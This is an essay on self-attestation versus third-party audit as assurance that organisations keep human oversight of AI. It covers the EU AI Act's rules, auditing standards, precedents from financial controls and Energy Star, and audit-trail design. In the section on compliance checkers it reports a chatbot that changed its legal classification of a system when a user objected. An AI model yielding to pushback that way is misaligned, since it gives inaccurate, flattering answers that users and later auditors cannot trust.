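# Self-attestation and third-party audit in the assurance of human oversight of AI

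## Human oversight and the kinds of assurance given about it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system in use and have the competence and authority to question its output, override it or stop it. Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices that use AI often state that they have such oversight. Assurance is whatever backs that statement for people outside the organisation. It ranges from a declaration that the organisation signs about itself (self-attestation) to an examination by an independent body against stated criteria (third-party audit). Assurance schemes specific to human oversight are new and small, and vendors wrote most of them. Much of the evidence on how accurate such statements are therefore comes from older fields, such as financial reporting, defence contracting and pollution control.

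Suppose a bank states, "A person reviews every loan refusal." A regulator, a customer or an insurer may act on that statement, but none of them can observe the reviews, so they need other grounds for believing it. The wording is also ambiguous. "Reviews" could mean that an officer reworked the application from the original documents, or that the officer clicked through forty cases in a morning. "Every" does not specify a period. "Refusal" may leave out applicants who gave up after the software offered them a loan at a much worse rate. Someone has to settle what the claim means before anyone can check it, and European law is a useful place to start. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) notes that several other countries, including Argentina and South Africa, also require human involvement in automated decisions, but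 less specifically.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan among its examples, so the bank's claim falls within the law's concern. The Act places duties on providers and deployers. *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. A bank that buys its scoring software is a deployer, and the software firm is the provider. Either can be the operator, the organisation whose oversight is being assessed.

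Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reprints the article in its guide for companies and goes through the abilities the overseer must have.

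At the bank, the loan officer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions, which might include knowing that the model learned from very few self-employed applicants. The officer must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too heavily. The officer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.31, for example, could be an estimated probability of default or a position in a ranking, and the two call for different decisions. The officer must be free not to use the system in a given case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, the officer must have a way to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the Act also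 requires a check by two people.

These are all things the overseer must be able to do, and the provider's duty is to supply a system that makes them possible. A screen with a working override button on every case could meet much of that duty even if no employee of the bank ever pressed it. Deployers have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26* text. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the resulting division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the person who may succumb to it works for the deployer.

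*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harms become less likely and less severe. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

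The bank's sentence covers only single outputs. This is a limitation because a model that has drifted against one group of applicants can produce refusals that each look defensible on file, and the pattern appears only when someone looks at them together. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. The bank's sentence would still be true of a loan officer in that position, with ninety seconds per file and a manager who discourages reversals.

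### Existence, operation and effect

An outsider testing the claim therefore needs separate evidence on whether the control exists, whether it operated in each case, and whether it worked.

Suppose the bank refused 40,000 applications last year. It can show that the control exists by producing a written procedure, a list of trained reviewers and a demonstration of the override screen, all of which an inspector could look at in a day. To show that the control operated, the bank needs a record of review for each refusal, and the inspector needs a way to match the reviews to the refusals. If 800 refusals have no review record, the claim that every refusal is reviewed is false, even though the procedure exists.

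Evidence that the control worked is harder to get. Suppose reviewers overturned 400 of the 40,000 refusals, or 1 per cent. If the model wrongly refused 400 applicants and the reviewers found exactly those, the review was perfect. If it wrongly refused 4,000, the reviewers caught at most one error in ten. The bank's records look identical in both cases, since an excellent model and an inattentive reviewer would both produce a low rate of reversals. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to know independently which refusals were wrong.

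Accountants faced a version of this problem long before AI. They issue two types of report on the controls of a company that processes payroll or data for others. One covers whether the controls are suitably designed at a given date, and the other also covers whether they operated over a period. People familiar with these reports know to ask which type a supplier holds. Claims about human oversight rarely come with a label showing whether they cover design alone or operation as well.

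Langer and colleagues see the same gap in how auditors might test for compliance with Article 14. An auditor can turn the article into a checklist: the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias because someone has explained it, and has a stop button. Oversight can meet every item and still catch no bad outputs. Their alternative is to test empirically whether overseers detect bad outputs, which costs far more and may not carry over from one workplace to another. They suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist leaves the answer unclear. That seems sensible, but it depends on auditors recognising when the answer is unclear, which is difficult because a completed checklist tends to look conclusive.

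### Who assesses, and what the assessment is called

The terms for who does the checking come from ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines vocabulary for assessing products, services and organisations. They distinguish assessors by their relation to what they assess.

In a first-party assessment, the bank examines itself. Its internal audit department also counts as first-party, however independent its reporting line, because it is part of the bank. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest as a user. For example, an investor that buys the bank's loans might send its own staff to watch the reviewers at work, or the bank might inspect its software supplier. A third-party assessor is independent of the bank and has no interest as a user.

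People often use the names of the activities interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion.

- **Attestation** is the issuing of a statement that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met. Any party can issue one. Self-attestation is the first-party form, which ISO/IEC 17000 terms a declaration.
- **Audit** is the work of gathering evidence and evaluating it against criteria. It can end badly for the organisation, so "we had an audit" is not yet good news.
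- **Certification** is attestation by a third party. It normally produces a certificate with a stated scope, and the scope matters: a certificate for the bank's management system does not cover the verdict on any particular loan.
- **Conformity assessment** is the umbrella term for demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection, audit and certification, and nothing in the term implies that an outsider took part.

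Two of these terms have a second meaning that can mislead. In accounting, an "attestation engagement" is nearly the opposite of self-attestation, because an outside accountant examines a statement that the company has made about itself. In the AI Act, "conformity assessment" has the narrower meaning of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

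In the narrower sense, conformity assessment covers Section 2, which contains Article 12, on logging, and Article 14. The deployer's duty to appoint competent reviewers is in Section 3, so a scoring system can pass its conformity assessment before any bank has assigned anyone to review its refusals. A bank that cites the supplier's conformity assessment when asked about its reviewers offers evidence that a control can exist, but not that its own staff used it.

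### Limited and reasonable assurance

Some independent examinations go much deeper than others. The most widely used terms for this difference come from ISAE 3000, the international standard that accountants follow when they give assurance on matters other than historical financial statements. They can apply it to almost anything for which suitable criteria exist, including a bank's statement about loan reviews, although it was not written with AI in mind.

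ISAE 3000 has two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must gather enough evidence to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level. The conclusion then takes a positive form. For the bank it might read:

> In our opinion, the bank's statement that a person reviewed every loan refusal in 2026 is fairly stated, in all material respects.

For limited assurance the practitioner does less and accepts a higher risk of being wrong, though the work must still add meaningfully to readers' confidence. The conclusion takes a negative form:

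> Based on the procedures performed and the evidence obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the bank's statement is not fairly stated, in all material respects.

The work behind the positive and negative wordings may differ greatly, though a hurried reader could take them for the same verdict. To support the positive wording, an auditor would probably draw a sample of refusals, trace each to the original records, and test whether the system could issue a refusal without a review. For the negative wording, the auditor might only need to interview the head of lending and compare monthly totals. "Nothing has come to our attention" is only as strong as the search behind it, so a limited assurance report has to summarise the procedures performed. A relying party should read that summary before the conclusion.

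Neither level of assurance is a guarantee, and ISAE 3000 attaches no percentage to either. The phrase "in all material respects" also allows for minor exceptions. A single unreviewed refusal would make the bank's claim literally false, but an auditor might well regard five in 40,000 as immaterial. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is relying on the report. An insurer pricing a portfolio can accept five unreviewed refusals, but an applicant who received one of them may not.

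The level of assurance is also separate from its subject. A report could give reasonable assurance, in confident wording, that a review procedure exists, yet provide no evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes. Limited assurance about how many mistakes they catch would often be more useful. When reading any such report, it therefore helps to know whether the practitioner examined the procedure's existence, operation or effect, and how thoroughly.

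### The law and the standards in late 2026

An auditor at either level needs criteria, and the criteria for human oversight in Europe are still incomplete. Langer and colleagues observe that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation can later defend whatever it did as the best available option.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. The new dates apply to Articles 12, 14 and 26. Until then, a contract, other law or the bank's own policy may govern a bank's statement about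 its loan reviews, but Article 14 does not.

Some systems will stay outside the duty for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an unaltered scoring model that went on the market in early 2027 without coming under Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it may limit particular requirements for Annex I products, including those in Articles 12 and 14, because product law already gives equivalent protection.

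Article 12 will matter most for showing that a control operated. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, high-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified a match. It does not explicitly require logs for credit scoring to identify a reviewer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues more broadly that typical logs record inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors but not whether anyone exercised oversight. If that is right, a provider could install typical logging and its customers would still have no evidence for a sentence like the bank's.

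Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one with a reference in the Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, as updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 one harmonised standard was out, on quality management for AI providers, and the rest were still in development. Lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

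Older guidance can mislead on the draft standard that matters most here. In December 2025 AESIA still referred readers to prEN 18229-1 as a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the standards bodies have since split it into three parts. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* now covers only logging. It went out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026, and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. The second part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-2), covers transparency.

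Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to the catalogue entry for its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and for testing for automation bias. The testing clause is the most interesting for assurance because it suggests that the drafters want evidence about how people behave as well as what the interface permits. The draft can still change before adoption, so auditors can cite it only as a proposal for now.

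ISO/IEC (2025) has also released a draft international document, numbered 42105, on human oversight of AI systems, with comments open until 16 February 2026. Its title describes it as guidance, which would help the bank design its review desk but would be a weak basis for certifying one.

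## How self-attestation works and how accurate it has proved

A bank can declare that a person reviews every loan refusal despite the missing standards. A self-attestation requires only a set of requirements, which the bank may write itself, and someone to sign. The most developed example for AI is the internal-control route in the EU AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk system carries out its own assessment and then signs an EU declaration of conformity. The firm that sells the bank its scoring software will have to take this route for new systems from December 2027. The bank will make a separate and much looser statement.

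### From scope to renewal

The first step in self-attestation is to define its scope. The supplier must name the system and its intended purpose, and decide whether it counts as high-risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V*, the declaration must give the system's name, its type and any other reference needed to trace it. A bank writing its own declaration would have to decide what "every loan refusal" covers, and each exclusion makes the statement easier to sign.

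Then comes the assessment. Simple schemes use a questionnaire, in which an employee answers yes or no to statements such as "Reviewers can override the output." Internal control is more demanding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out three checks for the provider to make:

1. Its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which include Article 14 on human oversight.
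3. The design and development process, and the monitoring of the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

Someone at the supplier would check that the file describes the override function, that the description meets Article 14, and that the engineers built what the file describes. The supplier also wrote the file, so a wrong assumption about how loan officers work could pass all three checks.

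The supplier's technical documentation also serves as its evidence file, and the Act requires it to include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The supplier does not have to show the file to anyone outside before signing, but an authority can demand it later. A bank's equivalent file would contain the review procedure, the training records and a comparison of refusals with reviews.

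The declaration must give the signatory's name and function, and the organisation they signed for. It must also state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility, and cite any harmonised standards the provider used.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July changes marked, sets out the publication requirements. The provider applies the CE marking, the EU's sign of product conformity, and registers most Annex III systems in an EU database before they go on the market. It keeps the declaration for ten years and gives authorities a copy on request. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking, so a buyer who sees no number on a scoring system can infer that the supplier assessed itself.

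The declaration has no expiry date, but the provider must keep it up to date and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider planned and documented them in advance. This trigger suits human oversight poorly, because oversight can change while the software stays the same. If the bank halves its review team and doubles each officer's caseload, the supplier's declaration still stands. A notified body's certificate expires after at most four years for Annex III uses and five for AI in Annex I products, unless the body reassesses the system and extends the certificate.

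The bank makes its own statement under Article 27. Before it first uses a credit-scoring system, it must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights, and the assessment must describe how the bank will implement human oversight. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, on a template from the Commission's AI Office. It must update the information if the arrangements change.

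The Article 27 description comes closer than any other document the Act requires to the statement "A person reviews every loan refusal." But the bank writes it before the reviews begin. Article 27 does not require the authority to check the description, or the bank to report afterwards how many refusals a person reviewed.

### When an outside body has to take part

A notified body is an assessor that a member state has approved and notified to the European Commission. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. Under the Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system.

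Most providers of AI systems listed in Annex III will never need a notified body to assess their systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, biometric systems may require one. Systems in the other seven areas, which include credit, recruitment, education and law enforcement, use internal control, in which the provider does the assessment itself.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
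|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing, restricted or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product specifies |

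Common specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt if standards are not delivered. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

If the human-oversight standard is still a draft in December 2027 and the Commission has adopted no common specification, a provider of face-recognition software would need a notified body, because it would have no complete set of standards to apply. A credit-scoring supplier would still assess itself, even though it would lack the same standard.

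Adding AI to a product does not automatically require a third-party assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, and according to the recitals to the 2026 amendment, on EUR-Lex, manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI.

Even a notified body would leave much of the bank's claim unexamined, because it assesses the provider's system and paperwork and would not normally visit the bank.

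The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses, but must first consider how effective internal control has been at preventing or minimising risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Internal control under the Act has no track record yet, so any judgement of its likely accuracy has to rest on evidence from other fields.

### What the signature commits the provider to

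The provider takes responsibility for meeting the Section 2 requirements when it draws up the declaration. If an authority later finds that loan officers cannot in fact reverse the score, the provider has no outside assessor to blame. Providers that breach their main obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

*Chapter XII* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets separate fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for giving notified bodies or national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. This provision would apply if an authority asked the bank for its review records and received doctored ones. A false sentence on the bank's website would not trigger it, although consumer, contract or securities law might apply.

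A bank may make the same statement about loan reviews on its website and in records that an authority demands, but it risks different penalties for misleading an insurer that reads the website and for misleading the authority. The insurer could improve its position by writing the claim into its contract with the bank, with a right to inspect the records.

### The case for self-attestation

The most obvious argument for self-attestation is that it can cover many systems quickly. Suppose a regulator is responsible for 2,000 AI systems and independent assessors can examine 100 a year. Examining them all would take twenty years, and most would be out of use by then. All 2,000 operators could submit declarations within months. Each declaration would be weaker evidence than an independent assessment, but in the first year declarations would be the only evidence about 1,900 of the systems. The US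 defence cybersecurity programme and the cloud-security register CSA STAR both accept self-assessment at their lower levels.

Having to sign an attestation also leads someone to check what it claims. An employee who must confirm that reviewers can override the software will probably ask for a demonstration, and one who must confirm that someone reviewed every refusal may discover that the log has no field for the reviewer's name. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reports that commenters in its public consultation noted similar benefits. They said self-assessments help to identify risks and limitations, build an organisation's ability to manage them, and give independent evaluators something to verify.

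An auditor can check a specific, dated statement but can do little with a bank's general assurance that it takes oversight seriously. If the bank states that officers reviewed all 40,000 refusals in 2026, the auditor can draw a sample, and a single unreviewed refusal contradicts the statement. The bank also cannot easily claim afterwards that it meant something else.

Without a named signatory, it may be unclear who is responsible for a false claim about oversight. The marketing department may have taken it from the supplier's brochure, while several managers each assumed that another had checked it. A person who has to sign the claim has a reason to ask for the evidence first, and an authority knows whom to question if the claim proves false.

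Self-attestation depends on someone occasionally checking. A signatory who expects no inspection has less reason to look for gaps and much less reason to report them.

### Scope, criteria and interest

The organisation that signs a self-attestation usually also decides what it covers. A bank might sign an accurate declaration about its mortgage desk, where officers have time to read the files, and leave out its much larger business in small online loans. A reader who sees only "our lending is subject to human review" would have no reason to suspect the omission.

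Vague criteria also leave room for interpretation. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into activities that an assessor could carry out. It sorts these into controls, such as procedures and documentation, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven activities for technical robustness and safety are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks, while all seven for human agency and oversight are controls.

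An assessor using the list would confirm that an operator can take over manually, that people can supervise and intervene, and that tamper-evident logs exist. Three of the seven items concern user consent, preferences and opt-outs, which have little to do with the loan officer. Buscemi and colleagues offer the mapping as a non-exhaustive starting point. Still, the oversight list shares the weakness that Langer and colleagues saw in checklists.

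The signatory also has an interest in the answer. At the bank, a "no" might delay a product launch or require more staff, and the person signing may report to whoever would have to pay for them. In NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US trade union federation AFL-CIO argues that self-attestation gives workers and the public too little protection, partly because companies typically certify themselves against guidelines that they or their industries wrote. NTIA recommends mandatory audits for designated high-risk systems, and says any audit should at least be able to validate an organisation's claims about performance, limitations and governance controls. An outside auditor paid by the operator may also have an interest in the answer, but an audit at least means that someone outside the organisation has examined the claim.

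### Company reports on financial controls

Some of the best evidence on self-reports with and without an outside check comes from US company accounts. Under section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of public companies must report each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective. These controls are the procedures that keep errors out of the accounts, such as a second approval for large payments. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to give a separate opinion on them.

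Small companies, generally those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, must file the management report but don't need an auditor's opinion on it. Congress made that exemption permanent in 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission widened it in 2020. Researchers can therefore compare companies that only self-attest with companies whose self-attestation is checked by an auditor.

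Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham, in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), used data from audit firms to identify who had discovered each control weakness. Both managers and auditors had tested the controls at the companies studied. Auditors had found about three-quarters of the weaknesses that remained uncorrected, usually by testing, and companies tended to rate weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did. The auditors' share may be overstated because managers had more time to correct the weaknesses they found early, and corrected weaknesses were not counted. Even so, managers had missed many weaknesses despite knowing that auditors would also test the controls.

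In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay studied companies exempt from audits of their internal controls. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that weaknesses the companies failed to report and correct lowered earnings by $719 million. They also found a delayed fall of $935 million in market value. Nobody can observe an unreported weakness directly, so these figures depend on inferring which companies had wrongly reported effective controls.

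Some evidence favors self-attestation. In *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* (2011), William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson used the different rules for small companies as a natural experiment. They concluded that management reports, combined with the ordinary audit of the accounts, may be a cost-effective alternative to a full audit of controls.

Companies sometimes report weak controls even when no auditor checks their assessment. In about 40 per cent of management-only reports in the late 2010s, companies admitted that their controls were ineffective, a far higher share than among larger companies with auditor opinions. The difference does not show that small companies are more honest, because they have fewer staff to divide duties between, so more of them probably had weak controls to admit.

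In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses at the time, even though their auditors had also given opinions on the controls.

The studies suggest that compulsory self-reports reveal many real problems but miss many others, and that outside checks catch some of what they miss. I expect self-reports on human oversight to do worse.

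US executives report against an established control framework and face criminal penalties for knowingly false certifications. Errors in a company's accounts also tend to surface eventually, when it has to restate them. But when a bank wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, the applicant borrows elsewhere, and nothing later forces the bank to correct its claim about human oversight.

### Energy Star and the products that did not exist

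Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. Until 2010, manufacturers largely certified their own products by submitting efficiency figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily a dishonest applicant could get the label and published the results in March 2010.

The GAO invented four companies and 20 products, then submitted the products to the programme. The programme approved 15, rejected two and never replied about three. The approved products included an alarm clock that ran on petrol and an "air cleaner" whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies then contacted two of the invented firms to buy products because the programme listed those firms as partners.

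The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. For two of them, it specified which firm had to do the verifying, and this control worked. For another, the GAO got round the requirement by simply certifying that the product met a safety standard.

The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the label, ended the old arrangement within a year. From 2011, manufacturers needed an agency-recognised laboratory to test their products and an outside body to certify them. The certification bodies also had to retest a share of the models each year.

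Most Energy Star labels were apparently accurate, despite the case of the alarm clock. When the agency's inspector general had real labelled products tested shortly before the GAO's report, 98 per cent met or exceeded the requirements. A scheme can fail to stop a determined liar, which is what the GAO tested, even if ordinary manufacturers' claims are rarely wrong, which is what the inspector general measured.

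The GAO's result applies fairly directly to human oversight. A register that accepts declarations without opening the evidence file would probably list a bank that has no reviewers. The reassuring 98 per cent figure applies much less well. Manufacturers were reporting a physical quantity under a standard test procedure, and a competitor could buy the same refrigerator and measure it again, but no outsider can buy a bank's review desk and repeat the test.

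### When employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Each employer decides for itself whether the law requires it to have an audit.

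That decision depends on how much humans are involved. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions can therefore conclude that the law does not apply and avoid the outside check, without having to file that conclusion anywhere.

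*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The remaining employers might have been breaking the law, but they might also have used no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

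Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that each group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. US discrimination cases commonly use four-fifths as a rule of thumb. Employers with worse results had an incentive to decide that the law did not cover them, although the study could not show that any had done so.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement and published the findings in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These are only potential violations because the auditors also had to judge from outside whether the law applied. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about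 two years, probably because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved.

Of the three fields, this one is the closest to human oversight of AI, and its lesson about scope applies almost unchanged. The AI Act similarly lets a provider exempt a system in an Annex III area by concluding that it is not high-risk. One permitted ground covers tools that do not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But the Act creates more of a record than the New York law, because the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. National authorities can also ask to see the assessment, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted this way, so most consumer credit scoring should remain subject to the high-risk rules.

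### Compliance checkers

Small firms without lawyers may prepare their self-assessments with an online compliance checker. The user answers questions about an AI system, and the checker reports which parts of the EU AI Act apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, chosen from 45 candidates partly for their popularity. The most visited had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

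The researchers wrote six test cases, ranging from emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits, to a spam filter. They ran all six through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They also compared all 12 tools with 18 articles of the Act.

Ten of the 12 tools covered prohibited practices and high-risk classification. Only five covered Article 14 on human oversight, and only one of those used a questionnaire. The European Commission's own checker was among the seven that did not cover Article 14. Five tools covered the deployer's duties in Article 26. Tao and colleagues suggest that fewer tools cover oversight because a few questions can sort a system into a risk category, while evidence about oversight lies in an organisation's processes and records.

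None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a legal conclusion. Someone who misunderstood "biometric identification" would get the wrong result. The tools' reports were also often hard to act on. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction.

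One chatbot reached opposite conclusions about the same system depending on which language model it ran on. In another conversation it classified a system as prohibited, then changed the classification to high-risk when the user objected. The objection was justified, but a user with a bad system could object in the same way. Tao and colleagues warn that people may learn to word their answers to get a favourable result, and that polished reports could make inaccuracies harder for a later auditor to notice.

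The study measured the tools but did not check whether any organisation signed a false declaration. Some of the checkers aim only to classify systems, so leaving out Article 14 is not necessarily a defect. The danger is that an operator could treat the result as evidence of compliance. For example, a bank could answer every question in one of the seven tools accurately, receive a report with the correct risk category, and file it as such evidence without having answered any questions about its reviewers.

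## What audit trails prove and what they leave open

Evidence about reviewers has to come from records of their reviews. An audit trail is a set of time-ordered records that lets someone later reconstruct what the AI did and what people did about it. If a bank claims that a person reviews every loan refusal and keeps an audit trail of its refusals, an auditor can test the claim case by case. Cryptography can make it very hard to change those records unnoticed, but it does much less to show that every refusal was recorded.

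### What a record of human review needs

A useful record of one review might look like this:

| Field | Entry for one refusal |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 102 |
| AI output and version | Refuse, score 0.31, model version 4.2 |
| What the reviewer saw | Score and two reasons on screen; payslips available but not opened |
| Reviewer's identity | L. Meyer, signed in with a personal account |
| Time opened, time decided | 10:14:05, 10:15:35 |
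| Decision | Refusal upheld |
| Reason | Income too low for the amount |
| Escalation | None |
| Final effect | Refusal letter left at 16:02 |

The officer upheld this refusal after ninety seconds without opening the payslips. An auditor can learn that only because the bank recorded the start and end times and what was on the screen. A record with one timestamp and the word "reviewed" would look the same whether the review took ninety seconds or half an hour.

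Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype that logs the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. Its field for human approval holds the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw. They recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, because a name in a text field is weak evidence when anyone who can write to the log can type one.

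*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), written on behalf of the software firm JFrog, proposes an evidence format for AI-written code that requires an accountable owner but not a reviewer. In the paper's worked example, the same person fills both roles. The format requires start and end times for the whole process, but these do not show how long the reviewer spent. It has separate fields for the model the organisation requested and the model that ran, which is useful if a supplier replaces a model without changing its name.

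The final effect needs its own field because a decision may never be carried out. An officer could overturn a refusal at 10:15, and the refusal letter could still go out at 16:02 if the mailing software never received the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists a mismatch between approved and executed actions among the threats an evidence system should address.

Investigators also need records that cover many cases. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic where an AI system drafts visit notes and some patients' follow-up appointments are late. Investigators would need to know which version of the system was running and who had approved its wider use. They would also want to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts almost unchanged, which can't be determined from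 a single note. Ojewale and colleagues say such information is often scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

Evidence of human oversight needs to include more than an organisation chart. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the named reviewer, their authority to decide, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds that software should create the record when the event happens, because a record that someone reconstructs at the end of the workflow depends on memory.

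The EU AI Act will not require most of these fields. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that Article 12 requires logging for system-level purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring operation, but not a full account of each decision. Even the minimum logs for remote biometric identification include the start and end of each use and who verified the result, but not why they agreed with it (Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a log can satisfy the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible.

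### Hashes, signatures and chains

Someone may later want to change the record. If a regulator asked about application 102, a manager could change the recorded time from ninety seconds to nine minutes. Tamper-evident records let a later reader detect such a change, but they do not prevent it.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from data. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a record of any length into 256 bits. Changing one character produces a very different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two records with the same hash. Everyone who checks a record must write it in exactly the same form before hashing it. Brömme warns that two systems can hash different bytes for the same event, for example by ordering the fields differently, and an unaltered record would then fail the check.

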